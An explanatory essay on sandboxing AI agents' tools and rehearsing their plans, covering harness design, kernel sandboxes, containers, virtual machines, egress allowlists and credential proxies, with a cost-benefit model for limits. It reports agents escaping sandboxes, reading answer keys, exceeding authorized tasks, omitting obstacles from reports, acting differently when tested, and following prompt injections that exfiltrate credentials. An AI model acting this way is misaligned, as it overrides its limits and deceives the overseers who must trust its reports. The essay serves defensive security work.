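# Sandboxing AI agents' tools and rehearsing their plans, however far the model is trusted

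## What an agent can change, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a task and proposes an action, then uses the result to propose the next one, until it treats the task as finished. Its actions are calls to tools, which are programs that read and write files, run commands, query databases, search the web or send messages. A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake may delete a directory before anyone checks.

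Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work on a programmer's own files, and more general assistants handle email, calendars and web accounts. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much of the surrounding system it may access, and whether anything should check its actions before they take effect. One position holds that tool access should stay narrow and that an agent's plans should run in a simulation before they affect anything real, even when everyone involved thinks the model is trustworthy. Competing positions would put the effort elsewhere. All of them depend on the fact that the model itself does not act.

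### The model asks and other software acts

A language model produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required input format. To use a tool, the model includes a tool call in its reply, which is a structured request that names the tool and supplies the inputs. The developer's program runs the operation, such as a database query, and sends back the result along with the conversation so far. The model then requests another tool or writes its final answer. It never receives a tool's code, only its description and results.

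*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. Codex adds each result to the text it sends the model, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Its main product is often the code it leaves on the user's machine, which the closing message only reports. The software around the model is called a harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of such software, notes that harnesses in commercial use cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time, because the loop could otherwise run indefinitely.

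Whoever controls the harness controls what happens between a model's tool call and its execution. The harness can carry out the call as written, alter it, refuse it, run it in a restricted environment, ask a person, or try it on a copy first. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw one of their five safety boundaries at this point, where a decision can still be "checked, delayed, or blocked" before it has side effects. They argue that failure begins when a system treats the model's output as ready to execute.

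Some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's application usually sees the call only after it has run. In those cases, only Anthropic can check the call before it runs.

Written instructions to the model don't fill the gap either. Codex's prompt describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, but a separate mechanism enforces those rules. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes the point about OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer and accounts, and about similar agents. These agents keep security guidance in text files that the model reads. Only the model enforces that guidance, so text that arrives later can override it.

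### One task in four calls

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a login page and message a colleague when it is done. The fix is ordinary work for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, it searches for the relevant files, reads several, edits them together and runs the tests.

The agent begins by reading the login code. Reading doesn't change the file, which is presumably why Claude Code launched with a rule that allowed reads but required the user's approval for writes, commands and network access (Anthropic, *How we contain Claude across products*, 2026). But the file's text is now part of the conversation, which goes back to the model at every further step, so a password in it could turn up in any later call. Ending the session removes the text from the agent, but not any copy that has already gone elsewhere.

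Next the agent edits the faulty function. This changes real state, meaning the files, records, accounts and outside systems where a change has consequences. The edit is easy to reverse if a copy of the old version exists. Anthropic says its development kit for agents has an optional feature that backs up a file before the kit's own editing tools modify it, so the user can return the file to its state at an earlier prompt.

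Then it runs the tests through a shell, a text interface that can start almost any program on the machine. The tool's name is little guide to what a command will change. One command prints a line of text, another deletes a folder, and the tests themselves may write to a live database if someone set them up to. Rewinding does not help, because Anthropic says Claude Code's checkpoints do not track changes that shell commands make to files. The development kit makes an exception for a file that the editing tools had already modified in the main conversation, presumably because it then has a backup to restore. So whether an edit can be rewound may depend on which tool the agent used to make it. A developer might still recover the file from version control, if it was stored there.

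Last, the agent tells the colleague that the bug is fixed. Once the colleague has read the message, no software can restore the earlier state, because the colleague now knows what it said. The agent can send a correction, but by then the colleague may have released the new version to customers.

The commit is the moment when a change becomes durable or visible outside and nothing can undo it automatically any more. (Programmers also use the word for recording edits in a version-control system such as Git, which they can usually undo while the record stays on their own machine.) In this task the obvious commit is sending the message, and a person willing to approve only one step would do well to choose that one. The shell command is harder to judge because it may also contain a commit, and a person can't tell from the tool's name whether it does.

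### Two things called a sandbox

People use the word sandbox for two different arrangements. In one, the agent does its real work in a confined place. Software outside the agent limits which files, networks and system functions it can use, but what it does within those limits has real effects. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only within the project folder, and gives it no network access by default. A bug fix it makes there changes the real project. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared with it. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent could still ruin the contents of a shared folder if it went wrong. The design aims to limit the damage to those folders, at least until the user connects the agent to outside services.

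In the other arrangement, the agent acts on an imitation of the world, so its actions have no real effects. The files are copies, the customers in the database are invented, and the mail server delivers nothing. Anthropic recommends something close to this for hosted tools from outside its own reviewed directory, which it advises running first on fake data in an environment where a malicious tool can do little damage. This combines confinement with imitation, which may be part of why the word "sandbox" has come to cover both. Zhou and colleagues describe cloud agents that work on their own snapshot of a filesystem with restricted network access. The snapshot keeps one task from contaminating another and makes the work easier to roll back.

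If a plan deletes the wrong folder, confinement keeps the damage inside the workspace, but the folder is still gone. Trying the plan on an imitation first reveals the mistake, though it gives no protection once the agent moves on to the real system. It is clearer to use "sandbox" only for the confined place and "rehearsal" for running or predicting a plan without changing real state, so that somebody can check its effects first. Some tools offer a dry run, in which they report what they would change. A rehearsal can also run the plan on a shadow copy, a temporary version of the state, before anyone accepts the changes.

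### Two principles from 1975

Engineers met an older version of this problem when many people began to share one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) opens with the example of an airline. A reservation agent may book seats, and may cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might want to keep that list from the reservation agent, so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Both employees use the same system, but they have different authority over what they may do with the data they can reach.

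The paper sets out eight design principles, two of which bear directly on agents. Least privilege requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the rule makes sense even without an attacker. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after somebody misuses a privilege. The agent assigned the login bug needs to read and write one project, run its tests and message one colleague. It doesn't need the customer database or the passwords stored elsewhere on the machine, so least privilege would withhold them even if the agent had never misused anything.

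Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Hosted tools create a similar problem for agents, because a tool's operator can change what it does after the user has approved it. Anthropic warns that a decision to trust such a tool at installation may no longer apply.

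The harder part is making the sandbox cover every tool. In January 2026, Bolin described Codex's sandbox as applying only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, were outside the sandbox and had to enforce their own limits. If the message to the colleague goes through such a tool, the sandbox restricts the test run but not the message. One could then truthfully describe the agent as sandboxed even though the sandbox doesn't cover its one plainly irreversible action.

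Pirch and colleagues describe agents in terms taken from operating-system security. They treat the model as an untrusted user, the software that runs it as the kernel (the core of an operating system, which decides what programs may do) and tools as the requests that programs make to the kernel. They examined OpenClaw and three agents of the same type. All four enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, which violates the classic rule of separating privileges. The researchers excluded coding agents, reasoning that these run under tighter control, so the result can't be extended to Codex or Claude Code without further evidence.

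Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They point out that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that proving a system meets it would require showing that every possible threat had been anticipated.

### Where the harm comes from

A model may make a harmful tool call by mistake, for example by misreading a project's structure and deleting a directory that the program needed. It may also make one while pursuing something its user did not ask for. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. On another occasion, a model identified the benchmark it was running on and decrypted the answer key. In these cases the models competently pursued a goal they had been given, but used methods that nobody had approved.

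An outsider may also steer the agent, usually by prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This can work because the user's request, the contents of files and the results of web searches all reach the model in one conversation, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions to follow. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. Vetting the tool does not prevent such an attack. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that passes its malware checks and then loads a project description that someone has poisoned. In the login task, the hidden text could be in a code comment or a library's documentation, so the attack could enter through the harmless-looking step of reading a file.

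Anthropic classifies both a model's errors and its pursuit of goals nobody requested as model misbehavior, and adds careless or malicious misuse by the user as another category. It also observes that more capable models are less likely to misread a situation or make obvious errors, but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

The harness often cannot tell these causes apart, because a request to delete a folder can look the same whichever of them produced it. But it can limit how much the request is able to destroy. Anthropic distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from its blast radius, which is the most harm an agent could cause with the access it has. Better training makes failures less likely, but every new permission can enlarge the blast radius.

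People who build and study agents disagree about what should happen between a tool call and its execution. Supporters of fixed limits would decide in advance which files, networks and system functions an agent can reach, enforce those limits from outside, and keep them however well the model behaves. Others want a person or an action classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks tool calls, to review each proposed action. Advocates of rehearsal would try the plan on a copy or a prediction of the real state, and let it commit only after checking its effects. Supporters of bounded authority focus on agents that are useful only because they work in outside systems. For these agents, they argue, isolating the agent's own machine matters less than limiting what it may do in those systems, such as letting it read a database but not write to it.

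## The argument for limits that do not depend on trust

In mid-2025, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026 that access was routine, and Anthropic says it made its developers more productive. The company's case for fixed limits starts from this change. It argues that failures have become less likely, but the blast radius, or the damage a failure could do, "only grows as capabilities and access expand," so its engineers have to cap it.

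The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that publishes security guidance, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an agent with an employee. In *CoSAI Year 2*, CoSAI (2026) argues that organizations should treat an agent as a possible insider threat, security teams' term for harm from somebody who already has legitimate access. An agent may be able to read an organization's secrets and change its code, and it has the skill to do a lot with both. The coalition uses "insider" to describe capability and access, not intent, so the label covers both a well-meaning agent that works around a control to finish its task and an agent that an attacker has taken over.

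### The premises

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Training and other defenses in the model lower the chance of a harmful tool call but never bring it to zero.
2. The damage from such a call depends on what the agent can reach and how capable it is, and both are growing.
3. Limits that software outside the agent enforces will reduce the damage, whatever caused the call.
4. Nobody can measure a model's trustworthiness well enough to rely on it instead of the limits.

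On this argument, deployers should restrict what an agent can reach even when they think the model is trustworthy.

Anthropic supports the first premise by noting that models are probabilistic. Training, instructions and classifiers change what an agent tends to do, but not what it can do. In its documentation for hosted agents, Anthropic tells customers that the model's behavior is not a security control, as Exame reported in *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). CoSAI adds that anyone who can retrain a model can remove its good behavior entirely.

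On the second premise, a deployer chooses an agent's access but has less control over its capability, which changes with each new model. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Two OpenAI models took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while an older one always failed. The models' safeguards were off and no security team was watching. Switching to a newer model may therefore increase the damage an agent could do, even if its permissions stay the same.

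The best support for the third premise comes from an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that checks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A more obedient model would not have helped, and a more suspicious one might have helped only sometimes. A block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer regardless of who was at fault.

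Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because limits take time to set up and rule out some useful work. Anthropic itself says that not deploying agents means giving up more as they take on work that once needed a person or a team. The first two premises also change the expected damage in opposite directions. If training halves the chance of failure every time wider access doubles the damage, the expected damage stays the same. Anthropic's post gives no rate for either trend, and without those rates, "less likely but more damaging" could describe a risk that is rising or falling.

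### A worked example

Let p be the chance that an agent fails harmfully on one task. Let Du be the damage from a failure if the agent is unrestricted, and Dr the damage if it is restricted. Let c be what the limits cost per task, including the value of any work they prevent. Restricting the agent pays when

p × (Du − Dr) > c

The left side is the average damage that the limits prevent per task. The limits are worth having if the agent fails more often than the break-even rate, c / (Du − Dr).

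Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer database, and an unrestricted failure would cost $10 million. Limiting which records the agent can change would reduce that loss to $10,000 and cost $2 per task. The limits break even at a failure rate of 2 divided by 9,990,000, or about one in five million tasks. The company should restrict the agent if it expects failures more often than that.

Anyone who claims that the model fails less often than that would need a great many tasks to show it from the agent's record. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tasks without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 2 in 10 million would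 take about 15 million tasks if none failed, and nearly 24 million if one did.

At 1,000 tasks a day, the company would need 41 years to build that record. A shorter record is weak evidence at these stakes. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the company could be confident only that the failure rate was below 0.3%, so the expected loss could still be as high as about $30,000 per task, while the limits that would prevent it cost $2.

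A fair objection to this use of the rule is that the inequality requires the best estimate of p, while 3/n is the upper end of the range consistent with the record. If the company began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its best estimate after n clean tasks would be about 1/n, so five million tasks would be enough. It would need fewer still if it had good independent reasons to expect a low rate. But those reasons would have to distinguish a model that fails once in a million tasks from one that fails once in ten million, and it is hard to see what kind of evidence about a model's training could do that.

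The example also assumes that the limits work. If they fail to contain a share q of the failures, the condition becomes p × (1 − q) × (Du − Dr) > c. If q is one half, the break-even rate only doubles, to 4 in 10 million, so even a rather unreliable sandbox can be worthwhile when the potential damage is this large. It is less worthwhile if the people who run it neglect their other defenses because of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of its test environments before the incidents it disclosed in July 2026.

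The formula uses expected value, so it treats one loss of $10 million as equal to five million losses of $2. But a company that would go bankrupt from the $10 million loss has reason to restrict the agent even at failure rates well below the break-even point.

### Where the answer flips

The same $2 limit gives very different results for other tools. These figures are also invented.

| What the agent may do | Damage without limits | Damage with limits | Break-even failure rate | Clean tasks needed to show a lower rate |
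|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the customer database | $10,000,000 | $10,000 | 1 in 5 million | 15 million |
| Email a list of customers | $20,000 | $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 |
| Edit a file that has a backup | $50 | $5 | 1 in 22 | fewer than 70 |
| Search public documentation | $1 | $0 | none | none |

A developer can find out within days whether an agent ruins as many as one file in 22. If it ruins fewer, the limit on editing causes more loss than it prevents. The limit on documentation search would cause more loss than it prevents even if the agent failed every time.

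On this reasoning, limits on a tool are justified regardless of trust when its break-even failure rate is lower than any rate the deployer could realistically demonstrate. Changes to the live database meet this condition, but edits to a backed-up file do not. The email tool falls in between, because a busy company could collect 29,000 clean tasks and then reasonably loosen the limits. Anthropic similarly observes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent may only read the data than if it may write to the live system.

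The table can understate the risk when one agent has several of these tools. Searching documentation carries little risk by itself, but a web page may contain a prompt injection, and an agent that has read the page may then misuse the database. Adding the search tool therefore raises p for the database, the row with the greatest potential harm. The deployer has to assess the tools as a set, or withdraw database access before letting the agent read unvetted pages.

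### Whether a good record carries over

The rule of three works only if the next task resembles those already counted and somebody notices every failure. A clean record may include failures that nobody saw. AISI has tested models for what it calls cheating, which means pursuing a goal in unintended or unauthorized ways. Every model it tested attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably report this when asked.

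Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). To collect 15 million tasks with the first model before the second arrived, a deployer would have needed about 200,000 tasks a day. A large provider might manage that, but few of its customers could.

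A newer version may also behave worse. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to exceed its authorized tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The episode is evidence against assuming that a new version deserves the trust placed in the previous one. But it counts against the strongest form of the fourth premise too, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public release.

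Some of the record carried over to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes these findings, along with another that the new model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. This makes the other findings harder to interpret, because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

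The most encouraging result has the same problem. In November 2026, Anthropic's Siren test gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5 misused resources outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, and the newest models did so in only 0.6% to 1.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Judging the newest models by Mythos 5 would have overestimated their rate of misuse at least sixteenfold. But the newest models also raised the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two oldest, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The researchers could not tell whether the newest models held back because they suspected a test or because of their training. Anthropic also cautions that the rates do not estimate how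 often such misuse happens in ordinary work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026).

Which of two models breaks restrictions more often can depend on the setting. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. In one comparison, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But AISI found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than Sol in simulated cybersecurity tests (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026).

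Both results may be correct. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and it warned that the model might have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. A company that wants an agent to maintain its database can't easily tell which of the two settings is closer to its own. Nearly three weeks before AISI published its findings, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings."

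Attackers create a different problem because they choose the tasks. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Persistence alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. A record from ordinary users contains few such campaigns, so it is weak evidence about p once somebody has a reason to attack. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a single well-chosen prompt produced a failure rate of 96%.

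The fourth premise is therefore strongest where failures are rare and severe, or where an attacker is likely. Tests can reveal a model that often exceeds its instructions, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but no published test comes close to distinguishing a model that fails once in a million tasks from one that fails once in ten million.

### The comparison with trusted employees

Companies give some employees very wide access. A database administrator can delete the customer records, and her employer relies on her not to. If a model behaves at least as well as she does, it may seem arbitrary to give it less access.

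One reply is that trusted employees face limits too. The airline in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper keeps the passenger list from its reservation agents without suspecting any of them. Many companies require a second signature on large payments, however long the first signatory has worked there. Organizations began to plan for insider threats because they found that vetting people was not enough, and CoSAI's comparison implies that they should apply the same caution to AI agents. Anthropic's remark about the contractor supports this, because if a person would have sent the credentials as readily as Claude did, the block on outgoing traffic should cover both.

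The other reply is that an employee is one person, while a deployer can run thousands of copies of a model. An employee who completes 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years completes 200,000 tasks. If she causes a disaster in 2 of every 10 million tasks, she has about a 4% chance of causing one during her career, and her employer could reasonably call her reliable. Ten thousand copies of an equally reliable model, working at the same pace, would complete 200,000 tasks in a day and cause a disaster about every 25 days.

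This reply proves less than it seems to, because ten thousand copies also multiply the useful work and the drawbacks of the limits by ten thousand. The number of copies by itself therefore doesn't change whether the limits are worthwhile, but the faults they share can. Ten thousand employees will rarely make the same mistake in the same week, but one misleading document, or one prompt that an attacker has found to work, can affect every copy that reads it. A company that could recover from losing one database may not survive losing all of them together, so the damage can grow faster than the number of copies.

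The objection still has force where limits would stop the work. An administrator keeps her wide access because she can't do her job without it. If restricting the database agent cost $500 per task in lost work instead of $2, the break-even failure rate would rise to about 1 in 20,000, and 60,000 tasks without a failure would be enough to show that the agent's rate was lower. A company might then reasonably grant the access based on the agent's record. Anthropic seems to have made a similar judgment when it gave Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier. It attributes the change both to the work that agents can now do and to better safeguards, so even a leading advocate of fixed limits loosens them when they prevent enough useful work.

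## How tool access is restricted

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out of the list that the harness sends to the model. An agent without an email tool can't call one, so no further check is needed to block the call. But a coding agent usually keeps its shell, which can do much of what the missing tool did. If a developer removes Claude Code's web-fetching tool, the agent can still run another program that downloads web pages. *Choosing the right tool safety approach for coding agents* (2026), a comparison of these methods by the software consultancy Scott Logic, describes a similar weakness in checking calls against rules before they run. An agent that is allowed to run its own code can write code that does what the rules forbid.

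Whoever leaves the agent a shell therefore has to restrict the programs that the shell starts.

### Confining a running program

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request that the kernel can refuse. A process sandbox gives the kernel stricter rules for one program and everything it starts.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Apple's Seatbelt, which checks a program's requests against a list of permitted files, services and connections. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, which gives the program its own view of the filesystem, with some folders read-only or missing, and a network with no outside connection. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex instead combined two Linux kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock limits which files a program can use. Seccomp filters the program's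 system calls, and Codex used it to cut off the network.

These rules apply no matter who wrote the command or what its name suggests. If the agent's test suite tries to delete a folder elsewhere on the disk, the kernel blocks the deletion. But the sandboxed program shares the computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could expose the whole machine. Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read nearly every file on the computer by default, including credential files, as Anthropic acknowledges. Scott Logic found that it also passed on environment variables, where programmers often keep keys. The agent's file tools and any MCP servers on the user's machine run outside this sandbox, so the user has to restrict them separately or put the whole Claude Code process inside a larger one.

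A container is one way to restrict an agent's access to tools and files. It has its own filesystem, shell and programming languages, and it can't see the developer's files unless she mounts a folder, which makes that folder available inside the container. The container still uses the host computer's kernel, and it does not protect a project folder she has mounted with write permission.

gVisor reduces the dependence on the host's kernel. It is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program in user space, the part of the system without the real kernel's privileges. It answers most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own to the host. An attacker would usually have to get through gVisor before attacking the real kernel. The extra layer slows system calls down, and some programs don't run on it.

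A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides up the physical hardware, separates it from the host. Small virtual machines such as Firecracker's simulate only a few devices, so they start quickly. Full ones can run an ordinary operating system but take longer to boot. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for Claude Code users, rates a dedicated virtual machine as providing the strongest separation but requiring high set-up effort.

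Even a virtual machine is poor protection if its owner mounts her entire home folder in it and leaves the network open. The agent could then delete her documents or send them elsewhere without escaping the virtual machine.

### Files, network and keys

File permissions can allow some actions and block others. Claude Cowork offers three modes for a shared folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The third mode presumably still lets the agent overwrite a document with nonsense. Anthropic also warns that a link inside a shared folder may point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow links before checking whether a location is permitted.

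Some files inside a writable project need protection as well. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, shell startup files, and scripts that Git runs automatically. A command that edited these files might gain wider access the next time they loaded.

Sandboxes usually control egress, the network traffic that leaves them, with an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and refuses all others. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its traffic and checks each requested hostname against the list. The list starts empty. The proxy also refuses a permitted hostname if it resolves only to local addresses, which protects services on the user's own machine.

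By default, this proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. It can detect that a command is connecting to a code-hosting site, but not whether the command is downloading a library or uploading the company's source code. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as GitHub's can let data out, and that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its real destination.

A permitted site can also run code for the agent. The programmer Simon Willison, in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”* (2026), describes asking Claude Fable 5 to test some virtual-machine software inside one of Anthropic's hosted sandboxes. The sandbox couldn't run virtual machines, so Claude added a temporary workflow to its branch of the project and ran the tests on GitHub's computers. This was harmless and even helpful, but whoever gave the session access to GitHub had also given it access to computers outside the sandbox, perhaps without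 realizing it.

File and network limits depend on each other. As Anthropic pointed out when it introduced Claude Code's sandbox, an agent that can read everything and connect anywhere could send out the user's login keys. An agent with unlimited access to files but no network connection could alter the system to get one.

Agents often need keys to do their work, and a credential proxy lets them use a key without seeing it. In Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that Willison reviewed in February 2026, code inside the sandbox gets only a placeholder for the key. When the code sends a request to a permitted service, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. An attacker who obtained the placeholder couldn't use it from another computer.

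The agent can still use the key for whatever the proxy lets through, so if a database key permits deletion, hiding the key doesn't protect the records. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a stricter proxy for Git in its hosted version of Claude Code. The agent holds only a limited credential, and the proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after checking the attempted operation, such as whether the agent is pushing code to the branch chosen for the task. This also limits what the agent can do with the key, but it requires a proxy that can interpret Git operations.

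### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different level of isolation for each of its three main agent products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after the session. The code can't access the user's computer, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's systems and protects customers from one another. This setup also prevents Claude from working on the user's own files or keeping a workspace between sessions.

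Anthropic assumes that Claude Code's users can judge a shell command, so it first relied on their approval. It later added the process sandbox, where most commands run without a prompt. This reduced permission prompts by 84%, but that figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Anthropic gave Cowork a full virtual machine because Cowork's users may not be able to judge shell commands. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a temporary token with fewer permissions.

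Cowork's agent at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no program outside could exempt it from those limits. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a user can turn the sandbox off by carelessly approving a request. Whenever Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, however, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside, so Claude can now help diagnose such failures. The company says this reduced security only slightly because the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some needed access to databases and other programs on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which of those servers to allow, as they would with other software.

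Anthropic found that it had misjudged several paths it had left open. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work, and an outside researcher showed that a user's files could be sent through it to someone else's account. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the current session's token. The company now treats every allowlist entry as permission to use everything the destination offers. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, but now waits for the answer before loading them.

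In these cases the weak part was software Anthropic had written itself. The company reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held up, and it attributes this to the years attackers had already spent trying to break them. That is a reason to build a sandbox from old components, but every product needs some new code to connect them.

### One sandbox per tool

A single sandbox around an agent usually has one set of rules for every request. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) propose separate sandboxes inside each tool. In their design, a tool's developer wraps every operation on files or the network in a small sandbox that receives new rules with each call. Another program analyzes the tool's code in advance, lists the effects the tool could have and checks that a sandbox covers them. Software on the user's side compares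 this list with the user's policy, then blocks the call or sends it with suitable rules, such as permission to write only in the current project.

A tool may do things that aren't in its description, a problem that the analysis addresses and the other layers mostly don't. In one of the paper's examples, a tool described as only writing a file also sends the file's size to an outside server.

The researchers recorded sessions with Claude models in three situations and replayed them under different protections. Each situation had an acceptable version and a harmful one. In the first, the agent edited the shell's startup file as the user had asked and saved a key in either the right folder or the wrong one. In the second, the agent used the file-writing tool with or without its hidden reporting. In the third, the agent published a project that might contain a secret key.

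Their prototype gave the right answer in all six cases. A fixed sandbox around all the tools was right in only three, the same as with no protection. It blocked the startup-file edit that the user wanted, and it let both leaks through. Turning off the sandbox's network access would have stopped the leaks, but it would also have blocked the publication the user had asked for. The code analysis without the small sandboxes was right in five cases.

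The test was small, and the researchers chose the cases. More importantly, they assumed that something had already supplied the correct policy for each call. In the publishing case, the policy has to reflect that the file contains a secret and that the user wouldn't want it public, and working that out is arguably the hardest part of the problem. The prototype also handles only tools written in the Rust programming language, and their developers have to add the sandboxes. Adam and colleagues show that fine-grained limits can work if the policy is right, but not that anyone can produce the right policy at the moment of each call.

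### Keeping the agent outside

Cowork's redesign is an example of a wider change. Many companies begin by running the whole agent inside a sandbox, because they can create the sandbox, start the agent there with the user's prompt, and collect its answer. *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026), by the infrastructure company Rivet, argues that this approach becomes difficult because sandboxes are built to run untrusted code and their contents are unpredictable.

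In November 2026 Willison, working with the AI lab Prime Radiant, released three sandbox servers for the opposite arrangement, in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and sends its code to a server that runs it inside. Claude Code, Codex and another agent called Pi can use any of the three. The servers include an optional allowlist proxy and can replace credentials as Deno does. Willison wanted to make it safer to try models that run on a person's own computer, in case one made a mistake or acted on a prompt injection.

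When the agent runs on the host and sends tool calls to a sandbox server, the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model's provider, because only the agent uses that connection. The allowlist could then omit this route, which Anthropic misjudged in Cowork's original design. However, the agent's own process has whatever access its owner gives it on the host, and the sandbox won't restrict any tools that don't send their work to the server.

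### A policy for one coding agent

Consider again the agent that has to fix a bug in a login page. Suppose its loop runs outside the sandbox, while every tool that handles files or runs commands works inside. An invented but realistic policy might look like this:

| Access | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The project folder; system programs and libraries | The rest of the home folder, including login keys and cloud credentials |
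| Writing | The project folder; a temporary folder | Agent settings and automatic Git scripts inside the project; everything else |
| Network | The site that supplies the project's software libraries; the team's code host, through a credential proxy and for one branch | All other hosts |

This is stricter about reading than Claude Code's default. It doesn't cover the message to the colleague.

The first call runs the login tests and needs nobody's approval. The harness passes the command to the sandbox, where the kernel lets the tests read the project and write a report to the temporary folder. One test needs a missing library, and the proxy allows the download because the library site is on the list. The harness then returns the test output to the model.

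For the second call, suppose a library's documentation contains a prompt injection telling the agent to upload the user's cloud credentials. The agent proposes a command that would read the credentials file and send its contents to an unfamiliar address. The kernel blocks the read, so the command has nothing to send. If the programmer had left a copy of the credentials in the project, the read would succeed, but the proxy would block the connection.

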